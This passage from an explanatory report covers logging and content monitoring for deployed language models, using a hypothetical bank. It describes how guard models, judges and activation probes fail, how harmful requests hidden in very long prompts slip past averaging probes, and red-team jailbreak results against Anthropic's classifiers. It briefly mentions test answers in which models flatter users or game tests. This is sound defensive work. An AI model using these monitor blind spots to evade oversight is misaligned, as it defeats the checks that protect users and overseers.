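If the bank buys directly from OpenAI, OpenAI keeps its own records. It separates abuse-monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its policies, from application state, which is data it stores so that a feature can work. Application state includes saved conversations and files that the bank uploads for its agent to search. If the bank asks for a long answer in the background, OpenAI stores the answer for about ten minutes so that the bank's software can collect it. An ordinary chat request generally leaves no application state.

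Administrative audit logs are a separate record of changes to the account. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, they cover events such as key creation, user role changes, failed logins and new settings. They contain no prompts or answers, so zero data retention does not affect them.

| Question after an incident | Abuse-monitoring log | Application state | Administrative audit log |
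|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone send with the bank's key, and did a classifier flag it? | Yes, for as long as OpenAI keeps it | The text only, and only if the feature stores it | No |
| Which uploaded files could the agent search? | Only those whose text reached the model | Yes, unless someone has deleted them | No |
| Who created the stolen key, and who changed the account's settings? | No | No | Yes, if the bank had turned the log on |
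| Which of the bank's customers wrote the message? | Only if the text or a label names her | Only if the text or a label names her | No |

Application state is poor evidence because the bank's own software can change it. Customers can delete files through the same interface they use to upload them, so a thief who has a key with enough permissions might be able to delete them too. The administrative interface offers no way to delete audit data. But audit logging begins only when an account owner turns it on, so a bank that turns it on after a theft will have no audit record of the theft.

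Investigators need the bank's own trace to learn what happened inside the bank and who the customer was. They can match this trace to OpenAI's records by time, or by a request identifier if the bank kept one.

### The log as a target

A log detailed enough to explain an incident is also worth stealing, because it may hold card numbers, passwords that staff pasted into a prompt, and private details customers gave the assistant. Agents add to the risk because they can resend earlier messages each time they call the model. If a customer types her card number in her first message and the agent then calls the model 20 times, the log could contain 20 copies of the number, and anyone cleaning the log would have to find them all.

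GitLab, which runs a platform for writing and storing software, avoids most of the problem by not collecting the text. GitLab's *LLM logging* prohibits the company's developers from logging user inputs or complete prompts without explicit permission. On GitLab's own site, a switch called `expanded_ai_logging` controls whether sensitive details are logged. When the switch is off, events are still logged, but only with the required fields. The switch can be turned on for only one user, so an engineer could study that person's problem without recording every customer's details. Customers who run GitLab on their own servers have a separate setting. The drawback of leaving out the text is that when something goes wrong unexpectedly, the prompts that caused it are usually missing from the log.

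A company that needs the text can redact it, removing sensitive parts before storing the rest. Software finds card numbers easily because they follow a fixed pattern, but it is much worse at finding sensitive details in ordinary sentences, such as "the alarm code is my daughter's birthday". Heavy redaction can also destroy evidence, for example by turning three different card numbers in a fraud case into three identical blanks. A common compromise is to replace each number with a code that is always the same for that number, so investigators can see that two conversations involved the same card without learning its number.

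Redacting one copy of a prompt does not change the others. If the bank redacts its own traces but has also turned on Bedrock's log, the original text remains in Bedrock's log, because Bedrock records the request and response itself. The bank would have to remove the card number before sending the prompt or redact Bedrock's log afterward.

Sampling, or keeping only some of the traces, reduces cost and the amount of private text stored. A sample is enough to measure average response times, but it can miss rare events. If the bank keeps a random 1% of traces and an abuser has 20 conversations, the chance that it keeps at least one of them is about 18%. OpenTelemetry names five fields that software should supply at the start of a span to help with sampling, including the type of operation and the model requested. The software knows all five before the model answers, so a choice based on them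 cannot take into account a later error or detector score. The bank could instead hold each trace until the run ends, keep every trace with a flag or a change to an account, and sample the rest. This takes more memory and means holding all the text for a short time.

The people who run the system are also a risk. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list insiders with access to logs and prompts as a type of attacker, and recommend access controls, approval procedures and separation of duties. At the bank, engineers might see only timings and error codes, while a small fraud team can read the prompts and outputs, with a log entry each time it does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes this division easier because it offers an optional record of inputs and outputs that is independent of the trace. The bank can keep that record in a store with tighter access controls.

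Separation of duties also protects the evidence, since the person who made a mistake should not be able to edit the record of it. Tamper evidence makes such edits detectable. One common method uses a hash, a short code computed from a text that changes if anyone alters a single character:

1. The software computes a hash of the first entry and stores it in the second.
2. It hashes the second entry, including the stored code, and puts the result in the third, and so on down the log.
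3. Every hour it sends the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators do not control.

If an administrator later changes 3000 to 30000 in an old entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. The administrator could recompute every later hash, but the last one would then differ from the copy held elsewhere. The method cannot detect an event that the software never logged, and it may miss edits made before the hourly copy is taken.

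### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will require some of this record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. The bank's card assistant is probably not one of them. Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness and filtering job applications as high-risk uses, so the CV button in the bank's recruiting software might count.

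The Act uses "provider" differently from the usual vocabulary for endpoints. It means whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the bank builds a credit-scoring system on a rented model and uses it, the bank is both the provider and the deployer of that system under the Act. The model's supplier must agree with the bank in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply.

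Developers must build high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the developer's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

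Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers too must monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, again at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions such as the bank keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Presumably, a Bedrock log in the bank's own account is under the bank's control and a provider's abuse-monitoring log is not.

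Article 12 does not require anyone to keep full prompts. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where Article 12 requires records of at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. For other systems, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. This is one interpretation of a broadly worded article, but the OpenTelemetry list, which has no approval field, is a good example of the gap the paper describes.

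None of these three duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, set new dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I). Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore remain exempt from all three duties.

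## Checking a single prompt or answer

The simplest way to monitor the text of prompts and answers is to check a single prompt, a single answer, or the two together, without considering what the same person sent earlier.

A detector can miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful texts it flags, so a recall of 90% means a miss rate of 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Lowering the detector's alarm threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

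### Five kinds of detector

The first four detectors in the table are in rough order of running cost, lowest first. The activation probe comes last, although it costs almost nothing to run, because it needs access to the internal activations of the model it protects.

| Detector | What it takes in | What it returns | How people make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Text | Match or no match | Somebody writes it |
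| Text classifier | Text | A score, often one per category | Training on labelled examples |
| Guard model | A written policy and the text | Safe or unsafe, and usually the category | Further training of a language model on labelled examples |
| General model as judge | Instructions and the text | A verdict, with reasons if asked | No special training; somebody writes the instructions |
| Activation probe | The protected model's internal numbers | A score, if necessary at every token | Training on labelled examples that have passed through that model |

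A fixed rule for the bank's assistant might block any prompt that contains "phishing email". Rules run quickly. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which compared safeguards for agents that control robots, found that a purely rule-based one slowed the agent only slightly. But this rule would block a customer who writes "I think I got a phishing email from you, what should I do?" and let through a fraudster who asks for "an urgent message from a bank's security team". Trained detectors can also flag harmless prompts if they depend too much on alarming words. Researchers test for this with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. The trained detector in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged 4% of them.

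To train a text classifier, people label thousands of texts as, say, hateful or not, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. It may do well on the task it learned and poorly on related tasks. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 free detectors on 79,331 English prompts. One small classifier, EthicalEye, caught 92% of the profanity but only 19% of the violent content. At the bank, it would probably flag a customer who swears about a refused card and pass a polite request for help hurting somebody.

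A guard model is a language model, usually a small one, trained only to classify content. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, says a guard model's one job is to decide whether content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. Meta's Llama Guard comes with a list of 14 categories of unsafe content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts a policy that the customer writes, so the bank could add "do not recommend individual shares" without retraining the model.

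Guard models often fail when the harm is implied. Harsh and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 19% of harmful prompts in categories where harm is usually explicit and 83% in those where it is usually implicit. They suspect that it relies on keywords. A guard is most useful on harmful requests that the protected model would answer, since the model already refuses many of the others. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes 105 such requests, of which an unmodified Llama Guard 3 caught about 5%. Retraining it on harmful and harmless variations raised the catch rate to 90%, but also raised its false positive rate on XSTest from 2% to 30%. Further changes to the training lowered the false positive rate to 13%.

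The bank could also ask a general model, like those that run chat assistants, whether the exchange breaks the rules. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) explains that the judging model's parameters (its learned numbers) stay fixed and the criteria come from the prompt. The bank can therefore change the criteria in minutes. However, judging every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

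Judges have trouble spotting wrong answers that have no obvious flaw. Suppose a user tells a model "I am certain that the answer is D", and the model abandons its own correct answer and argues for D. Its reasoning may contain no single sentence that looks wrong. In one test, Qwen3-14B, acting as the judge, missed 49% of such cases.

An activation probe is a small classifier that works on the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The bank could attach one to a model it downloaded and ran itself, but not to a model it rents through Amazon Bedrock, because those numbers stay on the host's machines. A simple probe can miss a short harmful request inside a very long document. Google's researchers had to fix this problem before they could use probes on Gemini.

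### How often guard models and judges are wrong

The table gives results for eight of the 14 detectors that Harsh and colleagues tested. The false-positive rates are calculated from the researchers' counts of right and wrong verdicts.

| Detector | Parameters | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 23% | 39% |
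| WildGuard | 7 billion | 26% | 41% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 31% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 55% | 26% |
| Llama Guard | 12 billion | 67% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 75% | 21% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.1 billion | 84% | 26% |

Harsh and colleagues argue that recall matters most and recommend Qwen Guard. They also found no meaningful link between a detector's size and its recall. A bank that relied on the table alone would not install any of these detectors, since even the one that flagged the fewest harmless prompts flagged a fifth of them.

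But the harmless prompts in this test were not much like those a bank would receive. They all came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web, and counted as harmless if their automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or below on a scale from 0 to 1. About four in five scored above 0.3, so many were borderline, and a flag on one may only mean that the detector's result differed from the automatic score. False positives should be much rarer on questions about card limits.

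Qwen Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and its lead also depends on the researchers' choice to count "controversial" as unsafe. Counting that label as safe lowers the model's recall from 84% to 47%, which would put it tenth, and its false-positive rate from 46% to about 7%.

The same detectors performed very differently in other tests. The ShieldGemma model that missed 55% of harmful prompts here blocked more than 98% of the harmful medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) and only 1.3% of the harmless ones. A larger ShieldGemma missed half the harmful items in *Safety-Flag* (2026) and flagged 4% of the harmless ones. *TRACE* (2026), by contrast, found that ShieldGemma models flagged harmless texts much more often than they missed harmful ones. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 38 out of 100 in the test by Harsh and colleagues on a measure that combines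 recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful). It averaged 81 in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which tested detectors on answers.

So a published miss rate describes a detector on one set of texts, with one policy and one threshold. This is also true of developers' figures for their own products, such as the 4.3% false positive rate and 9.5% miss rate that *HaloGuard 2.0* reports for a small guard that checks prompts. The bank would learn more by testing detectors on a few hundred of its own conversations, labelled by its staff.

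Paying for a general model does not guarantee fewer mistakes. In *Safety-Flag*, general models on average missed 18% of harmful items and flagged 33% of harmless ones. WildGuard, a dedicated guard with 7 billion parameters, missed 11% and flagged 13%. Some of the guards may have benefited from seeing parts of the tests in training.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general models as judges of another model's behavior. Each of its 1,505 test pairs contained two answers to the same task, one with misbehavior and one without. Some of the bad answers broke safety rules, for example by supplying insecure code. Others deferred to the user's opinion, or satisfied a test without solving the problem. The judge received the task and one answer, and returned "true" or "false". In a second version, it also had to quote the evidence.

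| Judge | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for quoted evidence reduced the misses of all four judges, but three of them raised many more false alarms, perhaps because a model that has to quote something will usually find a passage. Showing the judge a few worked examples instead helped some models and not others.

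Special training did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to spot insecure code. Its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of code that gamed its tests. The researchers mostly chose cheap judges, and all four in the table are now old, so a current frontier model would probably do better, though it would cost more per check. The researchers also provoked much of the misbehaviour with planted hints so that they could be sure which answers were bad, which makes the cases clearer than many real ones.

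### Before delivery or after

An inline check runs before an output is delivered and can stop it, while an asynchronous check runs afterwards. The bank might use a fast guard inline and a slower judge to review a sample of the day's conversations at night.

Inline checks make the customer wait. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) measured typical delays of 20 milliseconds for the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, 63 for a larger version and 243 for one of Nvidia's guards. A single 63-millisecond delay is too short to notice, but the delays would add up to about a second and a half if an agent called its model a dozen times, with a check on every prompt and output.

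An asynchronous check adds no delay, so it can use a detector that needs more time and compute, but it finishes too late to block the output. That may be tolerable for a rude reply, which the bank can apologise for, but a money transfer made by a tool call will already have gone through. It makes sense to put the inline checks in front of the tools whose actions are hardest to undo.

Streaming complicates inline checks, because waiting for the last token would leave the customer with a blank screen for several seconds. The detector therefore has to assess the answer repeatedly while it is still incomplete. An answer that begins "Phishing emails work by creating a sense of urgency" might continue with advice on spotting them or with a template for sending them.

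*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to predict at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the answer stops and does not resume, but text already on the customer's screen stays there. Because a single high score is enough to stop an answer, the researchers gradually changed the training to use the highest score so far.

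Another difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole answers. If the same harmless opening appears in one harmful answer and one harmless answer, ordinary training pushes its score towards 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by giving each token a weight in training that rises steeply with its score. A harmless opening with a low score then hardly counts, even when the answer later becomes harmful, while a high score in a harmless answer counts heavily. The paper also averaged scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word would not get an answer flagged.

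The software around the detector can also fail. When Sharma and colleagues paid people to try to break their system, one participant seemed to have succeeded completely. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

### What a two-stage cascade costs

A company can reduce the cost of checking by running a cheap detector on everything and a more expensive one only on what the cheap one finds suspicious. This is called a cascade. If the cheap stage costs c1 per exchange, the expensive stage costs c2, and the cheap stage passes on a share p of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

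c1 + p × c2

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c2 set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that average, so reducing its compute is the obvious way to save more. The researchers later replaced it with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. The average becomes 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the eightfold saving they report.

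A cascade saves money only if the first stage passes on a small enough share of traffic. If c1 is a third of c2 and the first stage passes on 70% of traffic, the average cost is 1.03 times c2, slightly more than sending everything to the expensive detector.

Checking in two stages can reduce recall, because a harmful exchange has to trigger both. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those it receives, together they catch 85.5%. Designers therefore set the first threshold low. The extra false alarms do little harm because they lead to another check, not a refusal.

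### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described a system that protected Claude against universal jailbreaks in the field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. The system used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as it streamed.

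The name comes from the training method, which starts from written rules that Anthropic calls a constitution:

1. Staff write categories of forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and of permitted content, such as explaining school chemistry.
2. A model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes prompts and answers for each category.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak styles. A language model invents further attacks.
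4. The researchers add ordinary harmless texts and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

When a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real cases. The classifier learns where the boundary lies from the permitted categories. Without them, it would tend to refuse anything about chemistry.

For the main test, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

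A second, practical version blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude on its own. It increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. People had not attacked this version the way they attacked the prototype, so its low refusal rate and the prototype's resistance describe two different systems. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* acknowledges that someone found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty on the first generation.

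The 2026 successor set out to fix a weakness in the older design, whose output classifier read only the answer. Some harmful answers look innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the older pair of classifiers with a single one that reads both the question and the answer, which made the system more robust but took 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute with the two-stage cascade, and reduced it further with the probe. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the answer streams. If the score is high enough, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

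Paid testers attacked each design, this time trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, a high-risk flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (older design) | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
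| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The large reduction in compute is credible because it follows from the arithmetic of the cascade. If the older design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the final design would add a little under 1%.

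The refusal rate improved less than the headline comparison suggests. The researchers compared their rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the first paper's 0.38%. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system does. Still, the final system refused only one exchange in 2,000, and its false-positive rate on that traffic is at most about 0.05%, since some of the refused requests may have been dangerous. If misuse is rare enough, most of those refusals could still be mistakes.

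There is less evidence on robustness. The final system had one flaw in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate in the table, but the cascade's rate would produce only 1.7 flaws in that many attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. Even at the older design's rate, testers would find one flaw or none about 12% of the time. People spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a method that got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail, which counts in its favour. Nobody found such a method for the cascade during its paid test either, but experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

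### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard for any detector to identify, because a request to find the weak points in a program looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the program's owner.

For every token in a prompt, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what the token means in its context. The simplest probe takes the list for each token from a layer in the middle of the model, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then averages over the n tokens of the prompt:

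score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j and w is the list of weights. Training the probe means running labelled prompts through the model and adjusting w until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on all layers of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small language model.

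Averaging the token scores fails on long prompts. Suppose the probe scores each token of a harmful request +5 and each harmless token −1. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 50 harmless ones averages +3, which is high enough to clearly indicate harm. If somebody puts the same 100 tokens into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is −0.999, and the probe cannot distinguish the prompt from code alone. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so this case is realistic.

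| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

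An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens still outweigh the few harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues tried a remedy called MultiMax, which uses the highest token score instead of an average. It finds the buried attack, but in a million tokens a harmless one is likely to score high by chance. One version caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The rolling-window probe is a compromise that averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so a short harmful passage stands out but a single harmless token with a high score usually does not.

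An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but training it took 22 times as much compute as training the rolling-window probe, which learned only from short prompts.

The researchers then combined the probe with a language model. The system accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the version they highlight, Flash judged 8% of the prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They put the cost of beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every prompt. If the probe were nearly free and every prompt cost the same, the cascade formula would imply that Flash judged 2% of the prompts. But prompts ranged from a few words to a million tokens, so the share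 of prompts sent to Flash can differ greatly from the share of the cost.

"Errors" here means a weighted average. The researchers counted a flag on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all real prompts are harmless and Google does not want to bother the people who send them. By this measure, Flash had an error of 2.0% and the rolling-window probe 2.6%, although they missed 21% and 42% of the disguised attacks, respectively. A company more worried about misses would set the weights differently and might prefer another detector. The uncertainty ranges for most of the combinations they compared also overlap.

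Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini. The paper covers only cyberattacks and only prompts, whereas Anthropic's probe also checks the answer as it streams. The researchers do not claim to stop an attacker who adapts to the defence, and they cite work suggesting that stopping one may be impossible. They see probes as a supplement to measures aimed at the user, which can draw on more than one prompt.

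## Rare misuse, false alarms and the response to a flag

The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends on both its error rates and the base rate, which is the share of traffic that is harmful. For many kinds of misuse, the base rate is so low that even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms, so a provider needs further steps between a flag and a penalty.

### Calculating precision

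Recall and the false-positive rate measure how a monitor does on requests already known to be harmful or harmless. A reviewer looking at a flagged request doesn't yet know whether it is harmful, so the measure they need is precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

Call recall r, the false-positive rate f and the base rate b. Out of N requests, bN are harmful, and the monitor flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Divide the true flags by all the flags, and N cancels out:

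precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A second check of every flagged request keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the monitor | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
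| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The monitor's flag raises the chance that a request is harmful from one in 100,000 to about one in 106. But a provider that banned every flagged user would be wrong about 99% of the time.

Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful requests would still have a precision of only 1%. The provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of the original rate, to make half the monitor's flags correct without a second check. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to detect intrusions does. The journal version, *The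 Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the necessary rate may sometimes be too low to achieve.

The second check does so well in the table because the calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. This means the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless request that the monitor flagged than any other harmless request. That assumption is often wrong. If one language model flags a novelist's kidnapping scene, another that learned from similar examples probably will too. If the second check kept 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 3,000 would remain and precision would be under 3%. Dependence can also help a little, because the harmful requests that the monitor catches are probably the blatant ones, which the second check is likely to catch too. The provider can measure these effects by testing the second check on requests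 the monitor has already flagged, but not by testing it on ordinary traffic.

### Why accuracy on a balanced test misleads

Researchers often test a monitor on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. On 1,000 of each, the monitor above would flag 950 of the harmful examples and 1 of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 97.5% and a precision of 99.9%. The same monitor's precision falls as harmful examples become rarer.

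| Share of requests that the monitor should flag | Precision at 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.05% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.001% (the example above) | 0.9% |

The rates of 0.05% and 0.01% are realistic for some sensitive subjects. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% indicate possible psychosis or mania. A system that looks for these messages has the same difficulty as one that looks for misuse. OpenAI compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

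Accuracy is an even worse guide on real traffic. A monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.999% of the 10 million requests, which is higher than the 99.9% accuracy of the monitor in the example.

Recall is also difficult to check after launch. The monitor in the example misses five harmful requests a day, among almost 10 million that it does not flag. Someone reading unflagged requests at random would have to read about two million to find one. A provider therefore has to estimate recall mostly from test cases it wrote or collected, and real offenders may phrase their requests differently.

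### Choosing a threshold

The number of cases staff can read in a day limits how low the threshold can be set. In this invented example, the same monitor runs at three thresholds, and the same second check follows each time.

| Threshold | Recall of the monitor | False-positive rate | Harmful cases reaching staff each day | Harmless cases reaching staff each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 89 | 1,000 |
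| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 86 | 100 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 63 | 10 |

If ten reviewers can each read 60 cases a day, the low threshold flags almost twice as many cases as they can handle. The backlog would grow by nearly 500 cases a day, and harmful cases would be delayed along with the rest. The middle threshold uses less than a third of the team's time.

The provider could hire more reviewers and choose the low threshold anyway. It would then catch three or four more harmful requests a day, but staff would also have to read 900 more harmless ones, or about 250 for each extra catch. That is probably a poor use of their time if the harm is a clumsy phishing email, and a very good one if it is help with a biological weapon.

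A general rule follows from the costs. If acting on a harmless case costs F, failing to act on a harmful one costs M, and p is the probability that the case is harmful, then acting is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

A review takes only a few minutes, so even a low probability of misuse justifies one. If a missed offender is four times as bad as a wrongful ban, the provider should ban at a probability above 20%. A police visit harms an innocent person more than a review or a ban does, which raises the threshold for reporting a user to the police, although the harm a report might prevent can also be far greater. One flag can therefore be strong enough for a review and much too weak for a ban. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring the alarms makes the system useless.

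A better detector can reduce false alarms without catching less. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. This would roughly double precision, the share of flagged images that are actually abusive.

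Results from outside users varied. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures don't conflict, because the first covers only the flags with the highest scores, a ban is a different outcome from a reviewer's confirmation, and abuse may be more common on one service than on the other.

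### From a flag to a ban

When the offender is a customer of a deployer, the provider often has only the deployer's account to act on. Suppose the bank had rented its model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and a fraudster was using the bank's assistant to write phishing emails. As Microsoft described its procedure in November 2025, the flag would pass through these steps:

1. Classifiers label harmful text in prompts and outputs by category and severity.
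2. Other software scores the account's pattern of use. Frequent or severe flags raise the score, as do repeated jailbreak attempts, which suggest intent.
3. A language model reviews a sample of the flagged text to confirm or reject the result.
4. If that review is not confident enough, an authorised employee may read the text on a secure workstation, after a manager approves the access.
5. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem.
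6. Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access if the abuse is severe, recurs or goes unaddressed.

The warning in step 5 matters to the bank because a suspension would take the assistant away from all its customers. The bank can use its own traces to find the fraudster and close that one account. Microsoft customers with very sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

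On ChatGPT, OpenAI can act against the user directly. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess a flagged conversation with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for a more detailed investigation. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

OpenAI has also introduced a milder penalty for people who look for child abuse material. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, ChatGPT shows the user a warning that explains the harm and points to specialist help, removes the conversation and locks the user out for 24 hours. Repeat offenders may face longer restrictions, a permanent ban or a report to the police. Most people flagged by mistake therefore face an upsetting accusation and lose access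 to ChatGPT for a day, but keep their accounts.

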